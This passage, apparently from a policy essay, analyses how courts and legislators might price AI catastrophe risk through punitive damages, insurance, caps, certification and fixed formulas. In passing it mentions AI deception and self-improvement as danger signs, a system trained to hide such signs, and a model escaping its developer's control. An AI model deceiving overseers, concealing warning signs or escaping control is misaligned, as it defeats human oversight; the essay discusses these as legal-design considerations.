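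If only living people count, the loss from an AI catastrophe cannot exceed the $80,000 trillion loss from extinction. In the example above, losses up to $10,000 trillion contribute $31 billion to N, and extinction, with a chance of about 1 in 3 million, contributes another $26 billion, for a total of $57 billion. If the chance of extinction were ten times higher, N would be $287 billion, and if it were ten times lower, about $34 billion. Fat tails therefore give juries a strong reason to use the average, which includes the worst outcomes, rather than the median or the most likely case. They also make the average depend on the chance of extinction, the probability experts know least about. Neither point is a reason to multiply the result by a further factor.

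Some people object to letting a tiny probability decide anything, however large the stakes. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but a large enough reward outweighs any doubt. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that anyone who refuses to let such chances dominate must either turn down enormous gains to avoid slightly more risk or have circular preferences.

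Courts can probably avoid the paradox, because the probabilities in most of these cases aren't that small. Governments routinely handle risks like the 1-in-100,000 chance in the running example. When American regulators clean up contaminated sites, they generally aim for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The mugger's promise is different because nothing supports it. A jury can insist on evidence for each route to disaster, such as test results that show what the model can do, and disregard any route whose only support is that nobody can rule it out.

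A fixed cut-off would be a mistake. If courts ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000, developers could make 10,000 releases that each carried a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and owe nothing for a total chance of about 1%.

It would be better to treat extreme estimates with suspicion. *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards* (Rasmusen 1995) models a court that measures damage with some error. A very high measurement is more likely than a moderate one to contain a large upward error, so the court should lower it towards the typical damage in such cases, and it should raise a very low one. The court also draws conclusions from the fact that someone sued. If plaintiffs can predict the court's error, they sue more often when it will overestimate their damage, so a court that doesn't know the typical damage should reduce every measurement. If they can't predict the error, a plaintiff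 who sues over what looks like a small loss probably suffered a larger one, so the court should raise its measurement.

Estimates of N probably fall in between. Plaintiffs and developers each choose their own expert witnesses, and many experts have published their views on AI risk, which makes much of the error predictable. The jury can correct for both sides' choices by asking what figure a typical expert would give, but the correction will be rough because nobody yet knows the typical figure for a frontier release.

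### Reasons to lean low

The clearest reason to charge less than N is that projects benefit outsiders. A small cut from the correct award hardly changes the total cost of safety work and accidents, but it saves some of these projects. In the running model, suppose that projects' values to their developers are spread evenly from zero to $100 million, and that each project brings other people $50 million. The best award is then half the correct one. If outsiders gain only $5 million per project, the best award is 91% of the correct one.

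The gain from such a discount is small. Halving awards in the first case raises the average net value per potential project from $72 million to $73.7 million, and a subsidy could do better, as Weil and Shavell argue. The calculation also assumes that the outsiders would lose their gains if the project didn't go ahead. If they could get much the same benefit from a rival's model, there would be little reason for any discount.

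A more general argument comes from antitrust law, where courts decide whether business practices harm competition. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should err towards leniency. If a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, other courts follow the precedent and everyone loses the benefits for a long time. If it wrongly allows a monopolist's practice, the high prices attract competitors, who eventually bring prices down. Jonathan Baker, among others, disputes this even for antitrust, arguing that powerful firms can keep competitors out for decades and that courts do revise their precedents.

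The second half of Easterbrook's argument fails for awards based on catastrophe risk. Competition corrects a monopoly because high prices attract rivals. But when awards are too low, the developers who take the most risk have the lowest costs, so competition helps them grow. Lawsuits over later near-misses might correct the error, but a catastrophe might come first.

The threat of excessive punitive damages might hold back a whole class of products for years, as lawsuits over old aircraft may have done until Congress acted in 1994. But legislatures can limit awards much faster than they can repair a catastrophe, and companies that pay too much usually have the money and the motive to lobby for a change. The people whom a catastrophe might kill have less reason to organise, since each of them faces only a tiny risk from any one AI release.

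The remaining argument is that charging a defendant more than its share is unfair. A jury that uses the mean in the three-figure example will charge $370 million to a developer whose true figure may well have been $10 million. Criminal courts lean heavily against that kind of mistake. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies that a jury should convict only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. This is the a/(a + b) rule again, with punishing the innocent as the worse error. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, but California and many other states demand clear and convincing evidence before they allow punitive damages.

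These standards could do a lot of damage if juries used them to set N. The jury in the example is certain that N is at least $10 million, 67% sure that it is at least $100 million, and 33% sure that it is $1 billion. A jury that chose the largest figure it thought more likely than not to be justified would award $100 million. One that wanted to be 75% sure would award $10 million, and society's average cost would rise from $38.5 million to $120.2 million. No standard of proof would lead the jury to award the average of the three figures. If courts want an unbiased charge, the plaintiff should have to prove the range of reasonable probabilities, and the jury should average over it.

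The unfairness is also less serious than it seems, because no one will ever discover a true figure. N describes the risk given what the developer knew or should have known, and the mean is the fairest summary of that. If courts use the mean, developers as a group pay the right amount over many cases. A deliberate margin above the mean is harder to defend to the company that pays it. However the evidence is averaged, the company pays more than the harm it risked, and the excess goes to plaintiffs whom the court has already compensated in full.

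### Stating a margin once

Legislators sometimes add margins openly. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set its limits on common pollutants, including lead, with "an adequate margin of safety". Craswell points to the rule that successful antitrust plaintiffs collect three times their damages, whatever the chance that the defendant would have escaped. A statute could likewise set awards for catastrophe risk at twice N, for example. In the running model, doubling a correct award raises the total cost of safety and accidents by only 6%, counting only its effect on care. Companies would also know about the margin in advance, which matters because the Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that fairness requires notice of how severe a penalty may be.

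A court acting alone would have more trouble justifying a deliberately high award. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, 37 times their compensation. It reasoned that the harm was small and that such a motel would often escape being sued. Those reasons explain why ordinary damages fall short, and a court can state them in a judgment. A court that doubled an award just to be safe would have no such reason, and the limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would probably defeat the award anyway.

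So any margin is more likely to be added without being announced. Weil's juries may pick any figure that a reasonable person could have reached. If reasonable people range from $10 million to $1 billion, a cautious jury can choose the top, and nobody reading the verdict could tell whether the figure was an estimate or a precaution. Jurors may also err in one direction without meaning to. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a chapter from a textbook by Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen, reports that most people treat unlikely events as impossible but exaggerate the likelihood of vivid ones, such as accidents at nuclear power plants. Many people think homicide is more common than suicide, although in 2009 the United States had about 18,000 homicides and 34,500 suicides. A jury that has spent a week hearing how AI might end the world may exaggerate the danger, while one that has heard of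 it only in films may set it at zero.

Using a cautious estimate at each step of a calculation compounds the overstatement. Weil's method multiplies the chance that a system is capable of a disaster, the chance that it would then cause one, and the harm. Suppose the 95th percentile of each estimate is ten times its median, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. If an expert uses the 95th percentile for all three, the product is 1,000 times the median. The true 95th percentile of the product is only 54 times the median, because all three are unlikely to be so high together. The mean is 19 times the median, so an award based on the expert's figure is 53 times too high. It would raise the total cost of safety and accidents to 3.7 times its lowest possible level, even before anyone added a margin. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and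 Richard Zeckhauser criticised American regulators for stacking cautious assumptions in this way.

Some upward adjustments are legitimate because they make the average more accurate. Weil's sum over known routes to disaster gives a lower bound, so an expert can reasonably add something for the routes nobody thought of. A jury that then raises the total because "there may be dangers we haven't imagined" makes the same correction again. To prevent this, a judge could have each expert state an average for each step and say what it allows for. If lawmakers wanted to set damages higher still, they could put a single multiplier in the statute, where developers could plan for it and an appeals court could see it.

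## Rules that make a wrong award less costly

A jury that averages the evidence carefully can still be wrong about N by a factor of ten. Lawmakers can limit the harm from such a mistake by adding a safety standard, an insurer or an advance fee, or by changing who pays and who collects. These rules introduce errors of their own, and most help with only one kind of wrong award, either too high or too low.

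### A minimum standard beside the award

In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together generally works better than using either alone. Liability leaves some firms too careless, because they can't pay in full or because their victims never sue. A regulator can force those firms to take care, but it can't tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. When both are used, that standard should be lower than if regulation were used alone, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires.

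In the running model, suppose a regulator requires at least $5 million of safety work. If awards are a hundred times too low, the standard cuts social cost from $101 million to $25 million. If awards are correct or too high, the developer already spends more than $5 million, so the standard has no effect.

A stricter standard wastes money when firms differ. Take the two developers from earlier, whose expected harms are 196/x and 4/x. With a $10 million standard and no liability, they cost society $40 million together. With a $5 million standard and an accurate award for each, the first spends $14 million anyway and the total is $33.8 million. That is $1.8 million above the lowest possible total, because the safer developer spends $5 million when it needed to spend only $2 million.

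Members of Congress have proposed both tools, and Representative Lori Trahan has proposed versions of each. She and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill covers oversight, independent evaluation and reporting. In October Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

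### Limits and prices

An award puts a price on risk, but a regulator can also limit the risky activity directly. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) finds that when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the activity is worth to the firm, a limit is the safer choice if harm rises steeply as the activity increases.

Suppose a developer is deciding how many copies of an AI agent to run. The first copy earns it $10,000, and each further copy earns $1 less than the one before. The first 5,000 copies do no expected harm, but each one after that does $4 more expected harm than the one before. The 6,000th copy earns about $4,000 and does $4,000 of expected harm, so 6,000 is the best number. A regulator can reach that number by limiting the developer to 6,000 copies or by charging it $4,000 a copy.

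If the first copy really earns $11,000, which only the developer knows, the best number of copies rises to 6,200. Under the charge, the developer runs 7,000 copies and society loses $1.6 million compared with the best outcome. Under the limit, it runs 6,000 and society loses $100,000. The losses are the same if the first copy earns only $9,000. If the harm from each successive copy rose by 25 cents instead of $4, and the 6,000th copy still did $4,000 of harm, society would lose $25,000 under the charge and $400,000 under the limit.

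A limit helps less with punitive damages than it seems to. Weitzman's charge was flat, but an award scaled to N rises with the danger. A developer that had to pay the actual expected harm in the steep example would run 6,200 copies, because it would weigh what it knows about its earnings against the whole harm. Kaplow and Shavell made this point in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002). A limit also doesn't protect against a mistake about the danger. A regulator that thinks each copy does half the harm it really does will set the limit at 6,667 copies, the same number a developer would run if it paid for half the harm.

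The better reasons for a limit are that it binds even a developer that has no money and that it can work without an estimate of N. If tests show that a model can design a dangerous virus, a regulator can block its release without knowing how likely a pandemic is or what it would cost.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to combine a duty of care for AI firms with the power to block unsafe models, and to override state AI laws. An override broad enough to cover tort law would also end near-miss awards in state courts. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent, and could either exceed $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly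 hurt. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe might never meet that test, so courts would still have to address that risk through awards.

### Insurance that grows with the danger

Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance, with the minimum cover rising as tests find more dangerous capabilities in their models. In the running example, a developer with less than $190 million to lose spends only the minimum on safety. If it must hold cover for the full $1 billion award, and the insurer bases the premium on the developer's actual safety work, the developer spends the right amount, $10 million.

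Insurance also helps when managers are too optimistic. Managers who think a near-miss is a hundred times less likely than it is will ignore the threat of an award, but they still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. The insurer has good reason to be cautious, since it pays for a disaster but doesn't share in the profits of a successful model.

An insurer's caution can make its premiums too high. In a paper on nuclear insurance, Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably because the insurer who most underestimates a risk tends to win the business. If the premium were 30% above the expected award, the developer would spend $11.4 million on safety and bear $22.8 million in total costs. The higher premium barely changes how much care the developer takes, but it stops projects worth between $20 million and $22.8 million to the developer.

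An insurer that can't observe safety work does much more damage. It has to charge a flat premium, which gives the developer no reason to spend more than the minimum on safety. Expecting this, the insurer charges about $100 million, and most projects stop. Insurers therefore have to inspect safety work, but their record is mixed. Trout collects cases in which they funded safety research and enforced safety codes, and others in which they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

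He concludes that a narrow insurance requirement would be better than a broad one with low coverage. The narrow requirement would cover only catastrophic risk, push the few large developers towards a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together, and bar a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns alone. With one insurer, nobody could win business by inspecting developers less. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), sent to a California working group, recommended a gentler combination of clear liability rules and incentives to insure.

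Weil's scheme also faces a legal obstacle. California and New York, among other states, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, on the theory that the wrongdoer should bear the penalty. Unless legislators made an exception, compulsory insurance there would cover the $10 million of compensation but none of the $1 billion in punitive damages.

### Capped liability on the nuclear model

The United States has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957. Operators buy private insurance, and after a large accident all of them contribute to a common pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would face strict liability, up to a cap, for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses", and would have to insure against that liability. Only developers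 would be liable for these events.

The cap keeps premiums affordable, and Trout would set it well above what developers could pay from their own assets. Up to that level, a careless developer can no longer rely on bankruptcy to escape liability. Putting all the liability on the developer also removes the advantage of handing risky work to a firm with no money, though it takes away that firm's own reason to be careful.

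Trout's definition covers near-misses, but he doesn't propose punitive damages for them, so a developer would pay $10 million for a near-miss that did $10 million of harm. The cap determines how much the scheme charges for the larger risk. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce activity without making developers more careful. A $200 billion cap covers 2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so k is 0.02. The developer in the running model would then spend $1.4 million on safety, and social cost would be $72 million. Raising the cap to $1 trillion would lower social cost to $34.8 million. Trout gives no data for his view that higher caps stop making developers more careful, and the model assumes they continue to, so the right cap depends on how far spending on safety can reduce the risk.

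The nuclear utilities' mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to the industry's inspection body. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, it took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Similar supervision is feasible for frontier AI because only a few companies build the models, but they compete with one another far more than electric utilities did.

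### Government cover that developers pay for in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers buy government insurance for losses above any cap. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee before each training run. The fee doesn't depend on a near-miss happening, a victim suing or the developer being able to pay later, so it addresses the most serious cause of low awards, which is that warning incidents may be rare.

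The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and ask experts, including the developers, how likely it was. To encourage honest answers, it would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards an answer for being more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of the experts choose an answer that they expected only 15% to choose, everyone who chose it scores the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Developers still gain from understating the risk, so Trout would leave a developer's estimate out of the calculation of its own fee and make sure most respondents were independent.

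Trout notes that American nuclear operators paid fees in proportion to a plant's maximum power, which gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. His own fee has a similar weakness. He recommends tying it to computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and his sample survey question concerns any system trained with a given amount. If a developer pays the same fee no matter how careful it is, it spends $1 million on safety, as it would with no liability. To encourage more spending, the fee would have to depend on each developer's precautions, which outside experts can judge only if they can see them.

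A survey also replaces many separate mistakes with one. If the experts' estimate of the risk is four times too high, every developer pays four times too much until the next survey. If a developer paid both the fee and near-miss awards based on the same N, k would be 2, so a court would need to deduct the fee from any award.

The cover would be worthless after an extinction, since governments couldn't pay then either, but the fee would still discourage risk as a tax does. Trout would spend the revenue on safety research and let developers steer it through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many backers. Under the standard formula, a project with $1 million from each of four developers receives $16 million in total, while one with $4 million from a single developer receives no public money. He says both the survey method and the funding method need more testing.

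### Making rivals share the bill

Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from inputs such as computing power and revenue. State guaranty funds already make insurance companies cover claims that an insolvent insurer can't pay.

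Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one of them risks the $10 trillion catastrophe. If it alone is liable, it can pay only a tenth of the loss, so it spends $3.2 million on safety and leaves $31.6 million of expected harm. Sharing liability among all five doesn't change its incentive, because it still loses at most $1 trillion. But its four rivals would then expect to pay $12.6 million between them. If it spent $7.1 million on safety instead, their expected bill would fall by $7 million, while its own costs would rise by $2.2 million. So the rivals have reason to pay for its safety work or threaten to stop cooperating with it.

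It is uncertain whether they would manage to do so. They would need to see one another's safety work, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that they could agree on standards. But rivals allowed to coordinate might also agree to slow down for profit. The scheme could also overcharge a careful developer if the formula measured the developer's size better than its danger.

Friedman worries that firms will take more risks if others will pay. His cleanest solution is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own assets first. He would allow exceptions when the firm's collapse would itself be dangerous, for example because a less careful company might buy its technology. In those cases, the firm could repay its rivals over time. He also notes that the scheme depends on ordinary liability law working well, because if courts rarely hold anyone liable, firms have little liability to share.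 The scheme covers only catastrophes, so a near-miss award that a small firm couldn't pay would stay unpaid unless lawmakers extended the scheme.

### Protection for certified developers

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) addresses high awards with a proposal to let developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would receive protection from tort suits over its customers' misuse of its models.

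Suppose certification requires $10 million of safety work and removes all liability. A developer in the running model will seek it if it would otherwise expect to bear more than $10 million, which happens when k is above 1/4. Awards a hundred times too high then do no harm. But if awards are a hundred times too low, the developer expects to bear only $2 million without a certificate, so it doesn't get one.

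The certifier's standard can also be wrong. If several certifiers compete and one requires only $3 million of safety work, a developer facing correct awards will choose that one. Social cost is then $36.3 million instead of $20 million. Ball expects competition to improve certifiers' methods, and proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

Ball's protection covers only misuse. Nobody misused the system in Weil's clinical trial, so a certified developer could still owe the $2 billion. But a certified developer would be protected if its model helped a customer make a biological weapon, and in such cases there may be no near-miss to learn from.

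In March 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 offered a much broader protection, civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May its sponsors had reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care that a plaintiff could rebut, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on September 9, 2026. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

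The law firm article *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, on Mondaq, says the meaning of that phrase is unclear but that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could matter most for punitive damages, since a jury would find it harder to call an audited developer reckless. The law lets auditors charge the companies they assess, but their payment can't depend on the result.

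The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that OpenAI supported, would require less of developers. It would accept the published safety documents, a developer's agreement to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or certain agreements with a federal agency. Because reckless developers would lose the protection, the bill would in effect set the same low standard of care as the recklessness test for punitive damages.

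### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), contains no punitive damages, so courts would not have to estimate N. They would measure harm that had already happened. The bill also contains no cap and no duty to insure.

The $1 billion threshold counts all property damage over twelve months, so twenty incidents of $60 million each would meet it, even though a single near-miss normally wouldn't. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure is a partial exception, because it counts as catastrophic harm whatever it costs and the bill's $5 million limit on civil penalties doesn't apply to it. A court could therefore impose a large penalty for a short power cut that might have been much worse. Such a provision might also help to justify punitive awards above the usual constitutional limit.

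The bill matters most for harm between $1 billion and what a developer can pay, where a plaintiff today has to prove negligence or a defect. She would still have to prove one of these for harm just below $1 billion, so both sides would spend heavily on arguing over whether the harm reaches that amount. The institute's separate proposal, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would bring frontier models under state product liability law. That would help the victims of smaller harms but wouldn't charge the developer for N.

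### A fixed formula in place of the jury's estimate

Robin Hanson's rule for near-misses would remove most of the jury's discretion. He suggests damages of (M + H) × Fⁿ, where H is the harm done, M is a fixed sum, F is a number above 1 that lawmakers choose, and n is how many of eight danger signs helped cause the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement and careless monitoring by the owner.

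If F is 3 and M is negligible, a $10 million harm with four danger signs leads to damages of $810 million, and one with five signs to $2.4 billion. The correct award in the running example, $1 billion, falls between them. One sign more or less changes the award by a factor of three, but an award three times too high or too low adds only 15% to the social cost of safety and accidents. Juries that chose freely between $10 million and $1 billion could add far more to that cost if their errors didn't average out. A formula also makes premiums easier to set and gives lawyers less to argue about, which answers part of Trout's objection to noisy awards.

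The formula's main weakness is that the award doesn't fall when the developer makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe tenfold but leaves the near-miss equally likely, with the same four signs. The developer still expects to pay $81 million, so the safety work saves it nothing. It saves money only if it prevents the near-miss or removes a sign, which cuts the payment by two-thirds. The formula therefore works only as well as its checklist of signs, and a developer might find it cheaper to teach its system to hide a sign than to make the system safe.

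Legislators could fix some inputs to the award and leave the rest to the jury. If a statute set the cost of an extinction and of a few smaller disasters, experts would argue only about probabilities. That would remove disagreements about values from the courtroom, and the award would still fall as the risk fell.

### Paying part of the award to the public

In Weil's clinical trial example, each of the hundred injured participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation. The developer should pay the full $2 billion, but the participants need not receive all of it. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), the law professor Catherine Sharkey argued that part of a punitive award should go to others harmed by the same conduct. Several states already take a share for public purposes. Indiana takes 75% of punitive awards, which would leave each participant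 with $5 million, and Georgia takes the same share in product liability cases.

Separating what the developer pays from what the plaintiff receives lets a court set the payment without also deciding how strongly to encourage lawsuits. Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che showed in *Decoupling Liability* (1991) that it is often best for the defendant to pay more than the plaintiff receives, because the higher payment encourages care while the smaller award discourages needless lawsuits. For near-misses, a smaller award would make the number of claims easier to predict. It would also remove the complaint that setting damages high as a safety margin enriches plaintiffs who have already been compensated.

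Settlements could undo much of this. Suppose both sides expect a verdict of $10 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages, and the state takes 75% of the punitive part. The plaintiffs would keep $260 million, while the developer would pay $1.01 billion. If they settle at the midpoint, $635 million, and call it all compensation, the state gets nothing and k falls to about 0.63. A state can prevent this by taking its share of settlements too, or by requiring a judge to approve them. Split awards could also push verdicts up if jurors award more when they know the money will go to the public.

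For AI, the fund would have few existing victims to pay. It could hold the money for victims of a later disaster, or spend it on the safety research that Trout's proposed fees would support.

### Where the designs stood in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety rules, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a Republican president.

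| Design | Error it mainly guards against | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standard with liability | Too low | FRONTIER Act introduced in Congress in July 2026 |
| Power to block a release | Too low, for extreme risks | Competing drafts in Congress |
| Insurance that scales with capability | Too low, when developers can't pay or are too optimistic | Academic proposal |
| Strict liability with a cap | Too low below the cap, too high above it | Academic proposal for AI; long in force for American nuclear power |
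| Government cover for an advance fee | Too low, when near-misses are rare | Academic proposal |
| Shared liability among developers | Too low, when one developer can't pay | Academic proposal |
| Protection for certified developers | Too high | California law since September 2026 makes an audit relevant evidence; broader Illinois bill introduced in February |
| Strict liability above a threshold | Too low, for disasters a developer could pay for | Model bill published in July 2026 |
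| Fixed formula | Both, when juries vary widely | Proposal on Hanson's blog |
| Split awards | Too high, when large prizes attract too many claims | In force in several states for punitive damages, with no special rule for AI |
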